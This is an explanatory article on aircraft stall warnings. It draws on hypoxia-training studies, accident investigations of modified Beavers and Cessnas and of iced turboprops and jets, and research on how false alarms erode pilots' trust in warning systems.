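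Of the 23 people, 13 (56.5%) reported hypoxia on the low-oxygen mixture and five (21.7%) reported it on normal air. They were therefore only 2.6 times as likely to report hypoxia when they were hypoxic as when they were not. With so few people, the true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 74%.

The symptoms show why recognition was so unreliable.

| Symptom | Share reporting it on normal air | Share reporting it on 9% oxygen |
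|---|---|---|
| Confusion or disorientation | 74% | 83% |
| Dizziness | 39% | 65% |
| Impaired vision | 35% | 61% |
| Shortness of breath | 13% | 39% |
| Headache | 35% | 17% |
| Nausea | 0% | 30% |

Confusion was the most common symptom of hypoxia but a poor cue, because almost as many people reported it on normal air. Wearing a mask and doing difficult tests may have been enough to cause it. Nausea was much rarer, but nobody reported it on normal air. None of the differences for single symptoms was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the table is better evidence that symptoms overlap between hypoxia and normal air than of which symptom to watch for. Buffet has the same weakness as confusion when the air is rough, because the pilot may feel shaking whether or not the wing is close to a stall.

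People rated their breathing lower on the low-oxygen mixture, and their ratings got worse over time. But the people who felt worst did not reliably have the least oxygen in their blood, so the feeling was a poor gauge of the danger.

Because the low-oxygen session always came second, participants who had noticed nothing in the first session might have expected something to happen, which would have increased the number of correct reports. Practice from the first session may also explain why the researchers found no significant decline on the laptop tests. In one respect, hypoxia was easier to notice than in a real emergency, because the researchers had told everyone to watch for it and asked them every two minutes how they felt.

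Even with training, hypoxia remains dangerous once symptoms begin. *Hyperventilation and Hypoxia Hangover During Normobaric Hypoxia Training in Hawk Simulator* describes young military pilots who breathed 6% oxygen during their first simulator session of this kind. On average, they recognised their symptoms when their blood oxygen saturation had fallen to 69%. The US Navy stops such training at 60%. They then typically took 25 to 42 seconds to complete the emergency procedures, but one pilot took 340 seconds.

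### When people do recognise the cue

The best evidence for natural cues also comes from hypoxia. *Contributions of Hypoxia-Awareness Training to the Familiarization of Personal Symptoms* cites an analysis of 656 hypoxia incidents in US Air Force flights. Of the 606 aircrew who had trained in an altitude chamber, 3.8% lost consciousness, compared with 94% of the 50 who had not. In the chamber, aircrew experience their own symptoms and practise using the oxygen equipment.

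The gap is very large, but training may not explain all of it. An untrained person who felt strange and then recovered might never have learned that hypoxia was the cause, so the records could over-represent untrained people who passed out. Trained aircrew may also have had different jobs and equipment. Nearly a quarter of aircrew detected the problem from their chamber experience, so many others must have noticed it some other way. In the paper's own survey, two-thirds of respondents recognised hypoxia from past training, while some discovered it during a routine check of the oxygen system.

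Hanakova and colleagues also cite military studies in which more than 90% of pilots recognised hypoxia after training, compared with a minority before it. The skill fades, so NATO allows no more than five years between sessions. Civilian pilots usually learn about hypoxia only in the classroom.

These results support Transport Canada's view that people can learn to use a natural cue. They also suggest that Air Saguenay's pilots recognised buffet easily each spring because they were expecting it, it grew slowly, and little else was shaking the aircraft. A hypoxia course that taught pilots to recognise only a slow loss of oxygen would have the same gap as stall practice without steep turns.

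No comparable experiment seems to have tested buffet on pilots who are not expecting a stall. A useful trial would put pilots in a simulated low turn, give them something to look at outside and count how many eased the column forward before the stall, with and without a horn. The simulator would need accurate measurements of how a Beaver shakes in a steep turn under power, including how long the shaking lasts.

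## What modifications do to the cue and to the alarm

Measurements of how one Beaver shakes before a stall may not apply to another, because owners have spent decades modifying these aircraft to carry more weight or use shorter stretches of water. Manufacturers have flown stall tests on Beavers with altered wings, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada says the results vary with the modifications.

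De Havilland's flight tests in the 1940s showed that buffet was a clear enough warning on the original wing. An owner who changes the wing needs new evidence that it still is. This problem is central to the crash at Ketchikan, Alaska, but it does not explain the later one at Tadoussac, because that aircraft had no major wing modifications.

### The Beaver kit that needed a horn

The Baron STOL (short take-off and landing) kit lets a Beaver fly more slowly. It gives the wing a new front edge along its full length, drooped tips, upright plates called fences on the upper surface, and seals for the gap between the wing and the flaps.

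Transport Canada flight-tested a Beaver with the kit in May 1990, and the NTSB's *Aviation Accident Final Report* on the Ketchikan crash quotes the results. With the gap seal installed, the stall warning no longer met the British requirements under which de Havilland had certified the aircraft. The testers wanted the manufacturer to either improve the warning or install a stall warning system, and the manufacturer added a horn.

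The testers found only that the aerodynamic warning fell below the standard with the kit installed, so some faint shaking may have remained. The NTSB quotes their report in its summary but goes further, stating that the kit "eliminated" the warning.

They also found that the rudder pedals did not always return to the centre after the pilot pressed them. The gap seal made this worse, especially in a climb. The fix was to add small fins to the ends of the horizontal tail and a ventral fin under the rear fuselage. The fins matter in a stall because a Beaver tends to roll if its nose swings sideways as it stalls.

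When the testers tried the horn in August 1991, it was too quiet. It also started 10 to 15 mph above the stall, and they wanted 5 to 10. The manufacturer made corrections, and Transport Canada approved the kit in July 1992. The FAA approved it in March 1993, relying on the Canadian work under an agreement between the two countries. Both approvals required the horn.

Defenders of the natural cue could cite this as an example of their system working. Transport Canada tested the cue, found it inadequate on this wing and required an alarm. It later declined to require one on every commercial Beaver.

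### The crash at Ketchikan

Promech, a floatplane operator in Ketchikan, had a 1959 Beaver with the Baron kit. Its pilots routinely disabled the horn by pulling a circuit breaker in the cockpit, because the horn sounded continually at low speed. Managers told the NTSB that they had relied partly on a marketing video from the kit's manufacturer. In the video, the narrator said the loud noise in the background was a horn that Transport Canada required but the FAA did not.

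The claim had some basis when the manufacturer made the video in May 1992. After the 1990 tests, Transport Canada's testers had recommended the horn for Canadian approval but only the fins for American approval. This difference is odd because American rules also required a clear stall warning, and the NTSB does not explain it. The FAA's approval, ten months after the video, did require the horn, but Promech kept using the video to train pilots.

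According to Promech's staff, the horn started 10 to 15 mph above the stall, the same range that the testers had rejected in 1991. Either the manufacturer's corrections had not fixed the timing, or the horn on this aircraft was out of adjustment. Mechanics tested the horn at each 100-hour inspection, most recently 12 days before the crash, but checked only that it worked.

The pilot was 27 and had about 1,200 hours in Beavers on floats. That April he had received 18 minutes of ground training, and no flight training, on how this aircraft and another modified Beaver differed from the rest of the fleet. For the Baron aircraft, this training consisted of watching the video.

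On 29 September 1997 the pilot took off alone in clear, calm weather to move the aircraft two miles. Witnesses saw it climb very steeply, and none of them heard the engine noise drop. At about 200 feet it turned sharply left, then rolled rapidly to the right and dived into the water. He died a day later. Investigators found the circuit breaker pulled and the flaps set for take-off. The aircraft had no ventral fin.

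After the crash, the Canadian test pilot wrote to the NTSB that he would expect "little, if any" clear stall warning from an aircraft in that condition. He described the Beaver's stall as docile, but the power-on tests had used no more than 30 inches of manifold pressure (a measure of how hard the engine is working), and take-off power is 36.5 inches. He found no record of a stall test at take-off power, which the accident pilot was probably using.

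FAA inspectors had inspected the aircraft 14 times in the previous 29 months, including 13 ramp or spot inspections. They recorded every inspection as satisfactory and did not mention the missing ventral fin. The small fins on the tail may also have misled them, because such fins are an approved replacement for the ventral fin on some other Beavers.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the steep climb and turn at low height, the unintended stall, and the decision to fly with the required horn disabled. It listed the pilot's overconfidence, the missing fin, the unclear video and the FAA's poor surveillance as factors. The horn might have saved him if he had left its circuit breaker alone, but it started 10 to 15 mph early, so it could already have been sounding during the climb, and he was used to thinking of it as a nuisance. It would have been more help if it had started at the right speed.

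Confusion about ventral fins continued. The Beaver that crashed in Alaska in 2007 was missing one, so Transport Canada called its configuration unapproved. But according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the 2004 installation instructions for that aircraft's weight increase had marked the fin "optional". Viking Air confirmed this in March 2008, then changed its position, and Transport Canada approved corrected instructions that July.

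An owner who followed the instructions could therefore have ended up with an aircraft outside the certified configuration, which makes it harder to blame operators for flying that way. Viking did not think the fin had mattered in that crash, because the aircraft had taken off below the Beaver's original weight limit.

### How a modified wing changes the warning

In straight flight, lift equals weight. Rearranging the lift equation gives the stall speed:

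V_s = √(2W / (ρ × S × C_L,max))

Most STOL kits lower the stall speed by raising C_L,max, the wing's maximum lift coefficient. A 10% increase lowers a stall speed of 60 mph to about 57 mph.

| Modification | How it adds lift | What it can do to the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge cuff | Gives the wing a rounder front edge, so the air follows the surface to a larger angle | Delays the stall and reshapes the area where a stall sensor sits |
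| Gap seal | Stops air leaking up through the gap ahead of a flap or aileron | May smooth out the disturbed air that used to shake the tail |
| Fence | Stops air drifting sideways along the wing | May keep separated air away from the part of the wing ahead of the tail |
| Vortex generators | Small vanes that stir fast air into the slow layer next to the surface | Delay separation, possibly until just before the stall |

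Buffet depends on the air separating from the inner wing, ahead of the tail, while the rest of the wing is still lifting. A modification can shorten the warning by delaying this first separation more than it delays the stall. In an invented example, a Beaver starts to shake at 65 mph and stalls at 60. After a modification, it starts to shake at 57 and stalls at 55. The pilot can fly 5 mph slower, but if the airplane slows by 1 mph per second, the warning shrinks from five seconds to two. The gap seal may have affected the Beaver in a similar way, though the NTSB does not give an aerodynamic reason for its effect.

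A modification can also move the first separation outwards. Designers often twist a wing so that its tips meet the air at a smaller angle and stall last, which keeps the ailerons working. The Robertson STOL kit for the Cessna 185 lowers the ailerons along with the flaps to gain lift. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A13P0278* describes tests that Finland's accident investigators flew with this combination after a crash. With the flaps at 10 or 20 degrees, the air separated first at the ailerons, and the stall spread from the tips towards the fuselage. Pilots lost some roll control before the stall, which was abrupt. Separation that starts at the tips is also less likely to shake the tail, though the Board's summary does not mention buffet.

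Some modifications might improve the natural cue. *Preliminary Study of the Effects of Leading-Edge Serration* (2025) reports tests of a wing that lost lift suddenly at about 14 degrees. A serrated front edge, which has an effect similar to vortex generators, made the stall smoother and caused it to begin at the back edge. A gradual stall could give the pilot more time to feel it. *Aerodynamic Study of Leading-Edge Protuberance* (2024) reports that bumps on the front edge keep air attached when it would already have separated from a smooth wing.

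These results are small-scale, though. Some of the tests in the second paper were at a Reynolds number (a measure of size and speed that affects how air behaves) of 180,000, whereas a light aircraft near its stall flies at a few million. The results do not show what a pilot would feel through the tail.

An alarm has a different problem because its sensor responds at one angle of attack. In straight flight at a given weight, it therefore sounds at roughly the same speed even if a modification has made the wing stall earlier or later. The table below uses a hypothetical horn that sounds at 67 mph.

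| Wing | Stall speed | Horn starts |
|---|---|---|
| As built | 60 mph | 7 mph before the stall |
| With a STOL kit | 55 mph | 12 mph before the stall |
| With ice | 70 mph | 3 mph after the stall |

The second row may explain why the Baron kit's horn sounded early in 1991. A cuff makes the timing harder to predict because it changes the flow around the sensor, so a horn on a modified wing could also sound late.

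### The replaced stall warning indicator

The approval for a kit that modifies the wing may also specify the alarm, but the specification is useful only if later mechanics know about it. On 13 June 2000, a privately owned Cessna 180 on floats flew slowly over McIvor Lake, British Columbia, at about 100 feet, probably to inspect the landing area. It entered a steep climbing turn, then its nose dropped and it hit the shore, killing all three people on board.

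The aircraft received a kit of cuffs, fences and gap seals in 1983. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A00P0099*, the kit's installation instructions named the required stall warning indicator, and any unlisted indicator needed separate FAA approval. About a year later, someone replaced the indicator without recording the new type. The indicator investigators found in the wreckage was not the required type. The filler that should have smoothed the join between the cuff and the wing was also missing.

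Routine inspections had not caught either problem. Mechanics normally work through checksheets from the aircraft's manufacturer, and Cessna's did not include these items. A manufacturer may not know that another company's kit exists, or may not approve of it.

The Board thought the unapproved indicator was probably not a factor in the crash. It was less sure that the alarm had worked. In the first tests after the accident, neither the sensor nor the horn worked. After several weeks in warm, dry storage, the sensor worked, but the horn needed several applications of power. The pilot had only 385 flying hours, and his flight checks had consistently shown weak airspeed control. The accident is therefore better evidence of how easily an aircraft can end up with unapproved changes than of how those changes affect its stall warning.

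### Several approved changes on one wing

Even when an owner follows every approval, the combination of modifications may be untested. A company usually tests its modification on an otherwise standard aircraft because it cannot know what else each customer has installed.

The Cessna 185 that crashed at Potts Lagoon, British Columbia, on 24 October 2013 originally had the Robertson kit. In 1988 a different company's cuff replaced the Robertson cuff, but the Robertson fences and lowered ailerons stayed. The aircraft also had larger floats, and in January 2013 it got wing extensions that raised its maximum weight from 3,350 to 3,525 pounds.

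Transport Canada usually makes the installer responsible for establishing that a new modification will not interact badly with the old ones. In this case, the installer's evaluation did not include stall tests, and Transport Canada did not require evidence of any. The aircraft had already stalled in a low left turn in September 2012 and hit the water hard, and the wing extensions were added during the repair.

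Pilots at Air Cab, the operator, generally believed that the aircraft stalled at about 40 knots, but no one had measured its stall speed. They normally took off and landed at around 60 knots, the speed they used for a less modified Cessna 185. The accident pilot had 3,137 flying hours, but only 8.5 in Cessna 185s. The accident happened on his first unsupervised day with the company, which was also his first day in this aircraft. He had trained in the less modified Cessna, which the company considered faster and more demanding.

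GPS data show that the pilot flew his approaches more slowly and banked more steeply than his colleagues did. Under low cloud he made a tight left turn over the lagoon, and the aircraft stalled and fell into trees, killing him and both passengers. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thought he had probably assumed a low stall speed that nobody had verified.

The stall horn may not have warned the pilot. The Cessna's original horn draws air through a hole in the wing, and the Board thought the modifications might have affected it. The reed worked, but crash damage prevented investigators from checking when the horn would have sounded. Air Cab could not recall ever hearing the horn in this aircraft, which may suggest a fault. But if the aircraft stalled at about 40 knots, a horn set to sound 5 to 10 knots above the stall would have stayed silent at 60 knots in straight flight.

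The Board raised a formal safety concern about combined modifications. Small companies maintain most light aircraft in Canada, and few can run aerodynamic tests. In 2012, after two crashes involving combined modifications, the NTSB had asked the FAA to give installers a checklist or other guidance and to require them to document how they checked compatibility. The FAA replied that it was developing guidance.

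### Ice as an unplanned modification

Ice is an unplanned modification that changes a wing's shape and roughness. It raises the stall speed, but the pilot cannot look up the new speed because it depends on how much ice has formed and where.

On 9 January 1997, Comair Flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, was descending towards Detroit on autopilot. Controllers told the crew to slow in steps to 150 knots, and the crew did so with the flaps up. During a left turn the aircraft kept banking further left, although the autopilot was turning the control wheel to the right. As the bank passed 45 degrees the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft rolled over and dived. All 29 people on board died.

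At 24,000 pounds, the published stall speed with the flaps up was 114 knots. The NTSB found signs that the aircraft was leaving controlled flight at about 156 knots. A 25-degree bank raises the stall speed only to about 120 knots, so it explains little of the difference. The NTSB's explanation was a thin layer of rough ice. In wind tunnel tests, rough ice covering only 5 to 10% of the protected area at the front of the wing caused a significant loss of performance.

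The alarm, a stick shaker, came too late. According to the FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, it started as the autopilot disconnected, when the speed had already fallen to 146 knots. The system had no adjustment for ice, and the rules did not require one.

The natural cues were also poor. The NTSB thought the pilots might not have been able to see the ice. Comair's manual described a speed loss of 10 to 15 knots as a good indicator of ice when the wing was hard to see, but this crew was slowing down on purpose. The autopilot hid another cue, as it had on China Airlines 006. The NTSB believed that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the force on the wheel increasing, and it concluded that crews should disconnect the autopilot in icing conditions.

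The crash was not an isolated failure of the EMB-120's warnings. The type had six icing incidents between 1989 and 1995. The NTSB reported that another EMB-120 lost control in 2001 at about 137 knots, when its stall speed without ice was about 115 knots. The alarms sounded, but the first officer did not specify whether this was before or after the loss of control.

A Cessna Citation 560 business jet stalled on approach near Pueblo, Colorado, on 16 February 2005, killing eight people. The table draws on the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) and, for the first row, on Aviation Week's *Don’t Depend on Stall Warning In Icing Conditions*.

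| Event | Airspeed |
|---|---|
| Stall without ice, from the flight manual | 76 knots |
| Expected stall with ice | 81 knots |
| Stall warning due | 86 knots |
| Actual stall, as the NTSB estimated it | About 90 knots |
| Approach speed the crew should have flown | 114 knots |

The expected figures allowed for ice to raise the stall speed by 5 knots, but the ice on this wing raised it by about 14. The aircraft stalled about 4 knots above the speed at which the warning was due, and the NTSB found no evidence that the warning sounded before the crew lost control.

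The NTSB mainly blamed the crew for letting the speed fall and not using the de-icing boots (rubber strips on the front of the wing that inflate to break off ice) on the approach. It listed the FAA's inadequate certification requirements as a contributing factor. *Thin but deadly* (Lacagnina, 2007) describes a second Citation from the same operator that flew through icing within minutes of the first and landed safely. The NTSB attributed the difference to the boots and the approach speed. Good procedures can therefore keep an aircraft from stalling even when its alarm is badly set. But the first officer of the aircraft that crashed suggested using the boots only moments before the stall, and a crew that reacts this late is the one that most needs an alarm.

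In ice, buffet can come before the stall alarm and still fail to warn the crew. On 11 November 1998, a Saab 340A began to shake while turning over Eildon Weir, Australia. The pilots reasonably guessed that ice had unbalanced a propeller. The aircraft then rolled without a prior stall warning and lost 2,300 feet before they recovered (Flight Safety Foundation, 2001). In 2002, a Saab 340B stalled in icing near Bathurst, also without an alarm, and its crew regained control 112 feet above the ground (Flight Safety Foundation, *Airframe Icing, Low Airspeed Cause Stall During Nonprecision Approach*, 2004).

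### The rule for warnings in ice

After the Comair crash, the NTSB recommended that every aircraft certified for icing have a horn or stick shaker that operates before a stall in ice. The American rule for large aeroplanes, *Stall warning* in the Code of Federal Regulations, instead normally requires the warning in ice to come by the same means as in clear air. A manufacturer cannot use buffet as the warning in ice if pilots rely on a stick shaker in clear air, but can if buffet is the usual warning and flight tests show it comes early enough.

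The rule includes no reasons, but the Eildon Weir incident suggests one. A crew that expects a stick shaker may explain away an unfamiliar vibration, particularly when ice could have caused it.

The one exception covers the period before the ice protection system is working. The warning may then come by a different means, but the pilot must be able to wait at least three seconds after it starts and still prevent the stall, compared with one second for the usual means. The extra two seconds give the pilot time to recognise the unfamiliar signal. The manufacturer must also show that the aircraft behaves acceptably if it does stall.

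Designers can meet the rule by making the alarm sound earlier in ice. On some aircraft, including the Phenom that crashed at Gaithersburg, the alarm sounds earlier only if the crew turns on the ice protection. Crews don't always do this, and the Comair crew never turned on the de-icing boots. The earlier setting also assumes a certain amount of ice, so heavier or rougher ice can still make the wing stall before the alarm sounds.

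### What to check after a change

After changing a wing, an owner first needs to know whether the natural cue is still there, because this decides whether the aircraft needs an alarm. Few small workshops could run a full test, which would cover take-off power, steep turns and the worst permitted loading with all the modifications installed. But a qualified test pilot could take the aircraft to a safe height, slow down gently and note the speeds at which the shaking, the horn and the stall begin. At Air Cab, one such flight would have replaced the 40-knot guess with a measurement and shown whether the horn worked, though not how the aircraft behaved in a tight turn.

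If the horn starts at the wrong speed, the installer has to adjust the sensor and repeat the flight. A ground test cannot replace this flight. The Cessna 180's manual includes a stall warning test before every flight, but a horn set for a different wing can still pass.

The kits on the two Cessnas came with no new stall speeds, and pilots were supposed to keep using the manufacturer's original figures. The safety argument for this is sound, since a pilot who flies at the old speeds has a larger margin, and publishing a lower stall speed might tempt some pilots to use it up. But pilots can already feel that the aircraft can fly more slowly, and without a figure they guess the new stall speed. A better manual would give the measured stall speed and a higher minimum speed for normal flying, and describe how the modified aircraft warns of a stall.

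A revised manual also has to reach the pilots. In April 1996 Embraer told EMB-120 crews to use the boots at the first sign of ice, but only two of the seven American operators had adopted the change by the time of the Comair crash. The others hesitated because pilots had long believed that inflating the boots too early could push thin ice into a hollow shell that the boots could no longer break. Later tests found no such problem on modern aircraft, and the old advice to wait for thicker ice had left crews exposed to thin, rough ice.

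Pilots should practise stalls in the modified aircraft, or in one with the same modifications, to learn what its warning feels like. After its crash, Air Cab began teaching pilots about the effects of modifications.

Inspectors need to know what each approval requires, since the manufacturer's checksheet may omit those requirements. They also need records of the parts on the aircraft. The Tadoussac Beaver's tail fins complied with an approved modification, but its horizontal tail came from another of the company's aircraft, and its logs did not mention the swap. For a Beaver with the Baron kit, a useful inspection would check for the ventral fin, confirm that the horn starts 5 to 10 mph before the stall, and look at the circuit breaker when the aircraft returns from a flight.

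## Whether people act on the alarm, and what false alarms cost

A correctly adjusted stall horn prevents a crash only if the pilot hears it, believes it and lowers the nose in time. Transport Canada concluded in 2019 that a horn would probably not have prevented most of the Beaver stall accidents it studied, and this was its main reason for not requiring one.

### The 2019 panel on the Beaver

In August 2019 the regulator asked a panel of experts in flight operations and flight testing to examine 13 stall accidents from 2001 to 2016. That December, the regulator told the Transportation Safety Board of Canada that the panel thought an alarm might have helped prevent four of them. The panel thought an alarm was unlikely to have helped in the other nine, because the aircraft was outside its certified envelope (in weight or balance, for example) or was somewhere a stall had become inevitable,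 such as a dead-end canyon. The panel also noted that poor planning had put several of the aircraft close to a stall with too little height to recover.

Four accidents out of 13 is about 31%, which could justify a cheap device. In March 2019 Transport Canada said the study would make a cost-benefit analysis possible, but its December reply did not include one.

The panel's argument about the envelope is weaker than it looks. An overloaded Beaver stalls at a higher speed than the pilot expects, but its wing still stalls at the same angle of attack. A horn that responds to angle of attack would therefore still sound before the stall, and would be most useful to a pilot whose memorised speeds were wrong. The argument is stronger for an aircraft loaded too far back, whose pilot may be unable to recover even after a good warning. It is stronger still for a dead-end canyon, where a pilot who responds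 to the horn may still hit the rock.

However, the panel found only that an alarm "may have been helpful" in the four accidents. Experts reading an accident report cannot know whether the pilot would have reacted, so the number of accidents in which an alarm would have helped could be lower than four as well as higher.

The panel also found little natural warning in some configurations. The Board took this as an argument for alarms, and rejected Transport Canada's claim that a horn in those configurations would leave the pilot little or no time to react. Transport Canada is right only if the wing stalls before a pilot can respond to the horn.

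Two measurements would settle most of this. Test pilots could fly a Beaver with a horn in the configurations that worried the panel, tighten the turn as quickly as working pilots do, and record the time between the horn and the stall. The simulator trial suggested earlier could measure how long busy bush pilots take to respond to an unexpected horn. If most of them would respond before the stall, the Board is right. On the same flights, the test pilots should count how often the horn sounds in ordinary flying, because pilots may stop reacting to one that sounds too often.

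### A horn that did not prevent a stall

On 8 September 2024, a Cessna U206F was photographing power lines near Lloydminster, on the Alberta-Saskatchewan border. After the observer took the last picture, the pilot began a tight right turn at 200 to 300 feet. The aircraft stalled and hit the ground three seconds later. The pilot died in the crash, and the observer died three days later.

The Transportation Safety Board's *Air transportation safety investigation report A24C0095*, released in January 2026, found nothing that would have prevented this aircraft's stall horn from working. According to Cessna's manual, the horn starts 5 to 10 mph above stall speed, but this aircraft had a Robertson STOL kit, which could have changed the timing. The aircraft had no cockpit voice recorder, and the investigation did not establish whether the horn sounded.

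The Board's figures give some idea of how long the alarm could have sounded. The aircraft was flying at about 86 to 92 mph with 10 degrees of flap. For that flap setting and a weight of 3,600 pounds, the kit's manual gives stall speeds of about 62.5 mph in straight flight and 89 mph at 60 degrees of bank. This aircraft weighed about 2,930 pounds, which lowers those speeds to about 56 and 80 mph. To stall at 89 mph, the wing had to be producing lift of about two and a half times the aircraft's weight, compared with twice its weight in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank. This is consistent with the onboard video, which appears to show the pilot pulling back harder than in the earlier turns.

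At 89 mph, a horn set to the margin in Cessna's manual would start when lift reached 1.8 to 2.1 times the weight. A pilot who pulls firmly could go from there to 2.5 times the weight in about a second. If that is what happened, the crash supports Transport Canada's argument about time. But the pilot may also have heard the horn in other tight turns and grown used to it.

The operator, KBM Forestry Consultants, responded by raising the minimum experience for low-level survey flights to 750 hours, or 500 for some pilots with relevant low-level experience. The accident pilot had 583. It also expanded its training on stall recovery and on the illusions that affect pilots close to the ground. Its list of changes does not include a different alarm or an angle-of-attack display.

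### How airline crews respond

Airline crews have a much better record with stall alarms. ATSB's *Stall warnings in high capacity aircraft* (2013) reviewed 245 reports of stall warnings and warning system faults from 2008 to 2012, mostly on aircraft with more than 38 seats. None of the events led to a stall. Almost all were brief and low-risk, and the crew responded promptly and effectively.

| Type of event | Reports |
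|---|---|
| Genuine warning of an approaching stall | 169 |
| False warning or system fault | 45 |
| Too little information to tell | 31 |

This is good evidence that trained pilots usually respond correctly to a stick shaker, but weaker evidence that they prevented 169 stalls. Only six of the warnings lasted longer than two seconds, and 81% of the genuine ones with enough detail to analyse came with turbulence, a gust or a change in the wind. Many would probably have stopped when the gust passed, whatever the crew did. Over half of the stall warnings happened in the cruise, late climb or descent, usually with plenty of height below the aircraft. A Beaver pilot in a steep turn at 175 feet doesn't have that height, and usually has no second pilot.

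Some crews responded promptly but incompletely. In 2008 a Boeing 717 crew turning towards Alice Springs lowered the nose when the shaker operated but kept the aircraft banked, though Boeing's instructions required them to reduce the bank. The shaker soon operated again. In 2010 the crew of another 717 had entered a weight more than nine tonnes too low in the flight computer, so it gave them too low an approach speed. The shaker operated on their first and second approaches to Kalgoorlie. They flew the third about 15 knots faster and landed. The alarm had operated because of an error that the pilots and the computer's checks had missed, but responding to it did not show the crew what was wrong.

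Crews reported 33 of the 209 stick shaker activations as false, but engineers found that the system had probably been working normally in seven of those cases. Those crews may still have lowered the nose when the shaker activated, and only afterwards decided that the warning was false. The ATSB advises crews to treat every warning as real until the aircraft is safe.

Only six of the 45 false or faulty cases were confirmed false alarms, in which the stick shaker operated. The rest were fault messages or computer failures. Six may be too low, because one major Dash 8 operator said that false stick shaker activations were common. Faults were much more common on some aircraft than on others. The ATSB cites a usual certification standard of less than one stall warning failure per 100,000 flight hours, but the reported rates per 100,000 hours were about 10 for the Dash 8-300 and 23 for the Fokker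 100.

### Why an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the time

The invented horn described at the start of this article looks accurate, yet only about 9% of its alarms are real. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If p is the share of turns that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous turns in which the horn sounds, and f the share of safe turns in which it sounds, then:

P(danger given an alarm) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

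For the invented horn, h is 0.99, f is 0.01 and p is 0.001, which gives 0.09. The result depends heavily on how common the danger is.

| Dangerous turns | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

If one turn in a thousand is dangerous, a horn that caught every dangerous turn would barely raise the share of alarms that are real above 9%. Cutting false alarms from 1% of safe turns to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%. When danger is rare, an engineer who wants pilots to believe the horn should therefore reduce false alarms first.

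The result also depends on what counts as danger. ATSB called a warning genuine if the aircraft was approaching a stall, even if only for a moment. It included three warnings that came early or did not suit the conditions, because the systems were working correctly. In 2011, for example, a Dash 8 crew had left a switch set for icing when there was no ice, so the shaker operated about 10 knots sooner than it should have. Far fewer warnings would count under a stricter definition, in which an alarm is real only if the aircraft would have stalled without a response. A pilot who hears a horn in many turns and always lands safely will probably judge it by something like the stricter definition.

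Even so, a 9% chance of a stall can be a good reason to act. Let L be the harm from not responding to a warning of a real stall, and C the harm from lowering the nose unnecessarily. Acting is worthwhile if 0.09 × L is greater than 0.91 × C, so L has to be more than about ten times C. At low height a stall can kill everyone on board, while easing the nose down usually loses a little height, so the pilot should act. The calculation is harder during a take-off towards trees at the end of a short lake, where lowering the nose could cause a crash.

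In the cockpit, pilots rely on habits formed from the alarms they have heard rather than making this calculation. At Ketchikan, pilots found the horn such a nuisance that they disabled it.

### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists separate two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, as when a pilot lowers the nose on hearing a horn. Reliance means skipping precautions while it is silent, as when a pilot looks at the ground for ten seconds without checking the airspeed because the horn hasn't sounded.

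Reliance frees attention for other work, but it is dangerous if the alarm misses real dangers. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and reliance only on how often it is safe when the alarm is silent. Only 9% of the invented horn's alarms are real, but when it is silent, the chance of danger is about one in 99,000. A rational pilot would therefore rely completely on its silence and still be sceptical of its alarms.

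*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people behave this way. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range, which it did in half of the trials. Eight students had no help, and each of the others had a voice alarm that either was always right, gave many false alarms, or missed many failures. The researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

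The two alarms were each correct in 60% of 80 trials. The one that gave false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The one that missed failures caught only eight of the 40 but gave no false alarms.

| Alarm | Average response time | Response time after a correct alarm | Detection score (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
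| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The detection score, d′, measures how well people distinguish failures from normal readings, with higher scores being better. False alarms made people slower and less accurate than having no alarm at all. Students whose system gave false alarms still responded to 93% of its correct alarms, but about 1.3 seconds later than students whose alarm was always right, apparently because they checked the gauge first. When an alarm that missed some failures did sound, students responded as fast as those whose alarm was always right.

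False alarms also reduced reliance, though in theory they should not have. The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. But they tracked the target worse even before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge anyway. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier recorded where people looked while flying a simulated drone, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Dixon and colleagues cite that study as showing that frequent false alarms drew attention to the gauges and away from other tasks.

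A delay of 1.3 seconds would matter in a Beaver because, by the earlier estimate, a horn set five knots above the stall would have given the Tadoussac pilot about three and a half seconds of warning. Pilots may not show the same delay, since the students had to do mental arithmetic to check the gauge, and a pilot might check a horn faster or have no time to check it. The groups were very small, and more than half of the alarms in the worst group were real, while a stall horn could easily have a worse record.

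### Why false alarms do more damage

One explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses, because a false alarm interrupts them. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tried to remove this difference. They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red signal meant that the digit was probably there, and a green signal meant that it probably was not. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so both false alarms and misses were easy to notice.

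In two groups, 90% of the green signals were correct, while the red signals were correct 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Students given the more accurate red signals also trusted the green ones, but those given the less accurate red signals showed no sign of using the green ones at all, although these were just as accurate. In the other two groups, the accuracy of the green signals differed instead, and this made no significant difference to how students responded to red. False alarms therefore reduced trust in the other signal more than misses did, even when misses were equally visible.

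The students would also have done better by following the signals. In the groups with the more accurate signals, following them every time would have given a d′ of 3.03, but the students scored 2.05 and 2.39 in the two rounds with signals. They gave too much weight to their own judgment of a blurred picture. A pilot who trusts his feel for the aircraft over an accurate warning horn may be making the same mistake.

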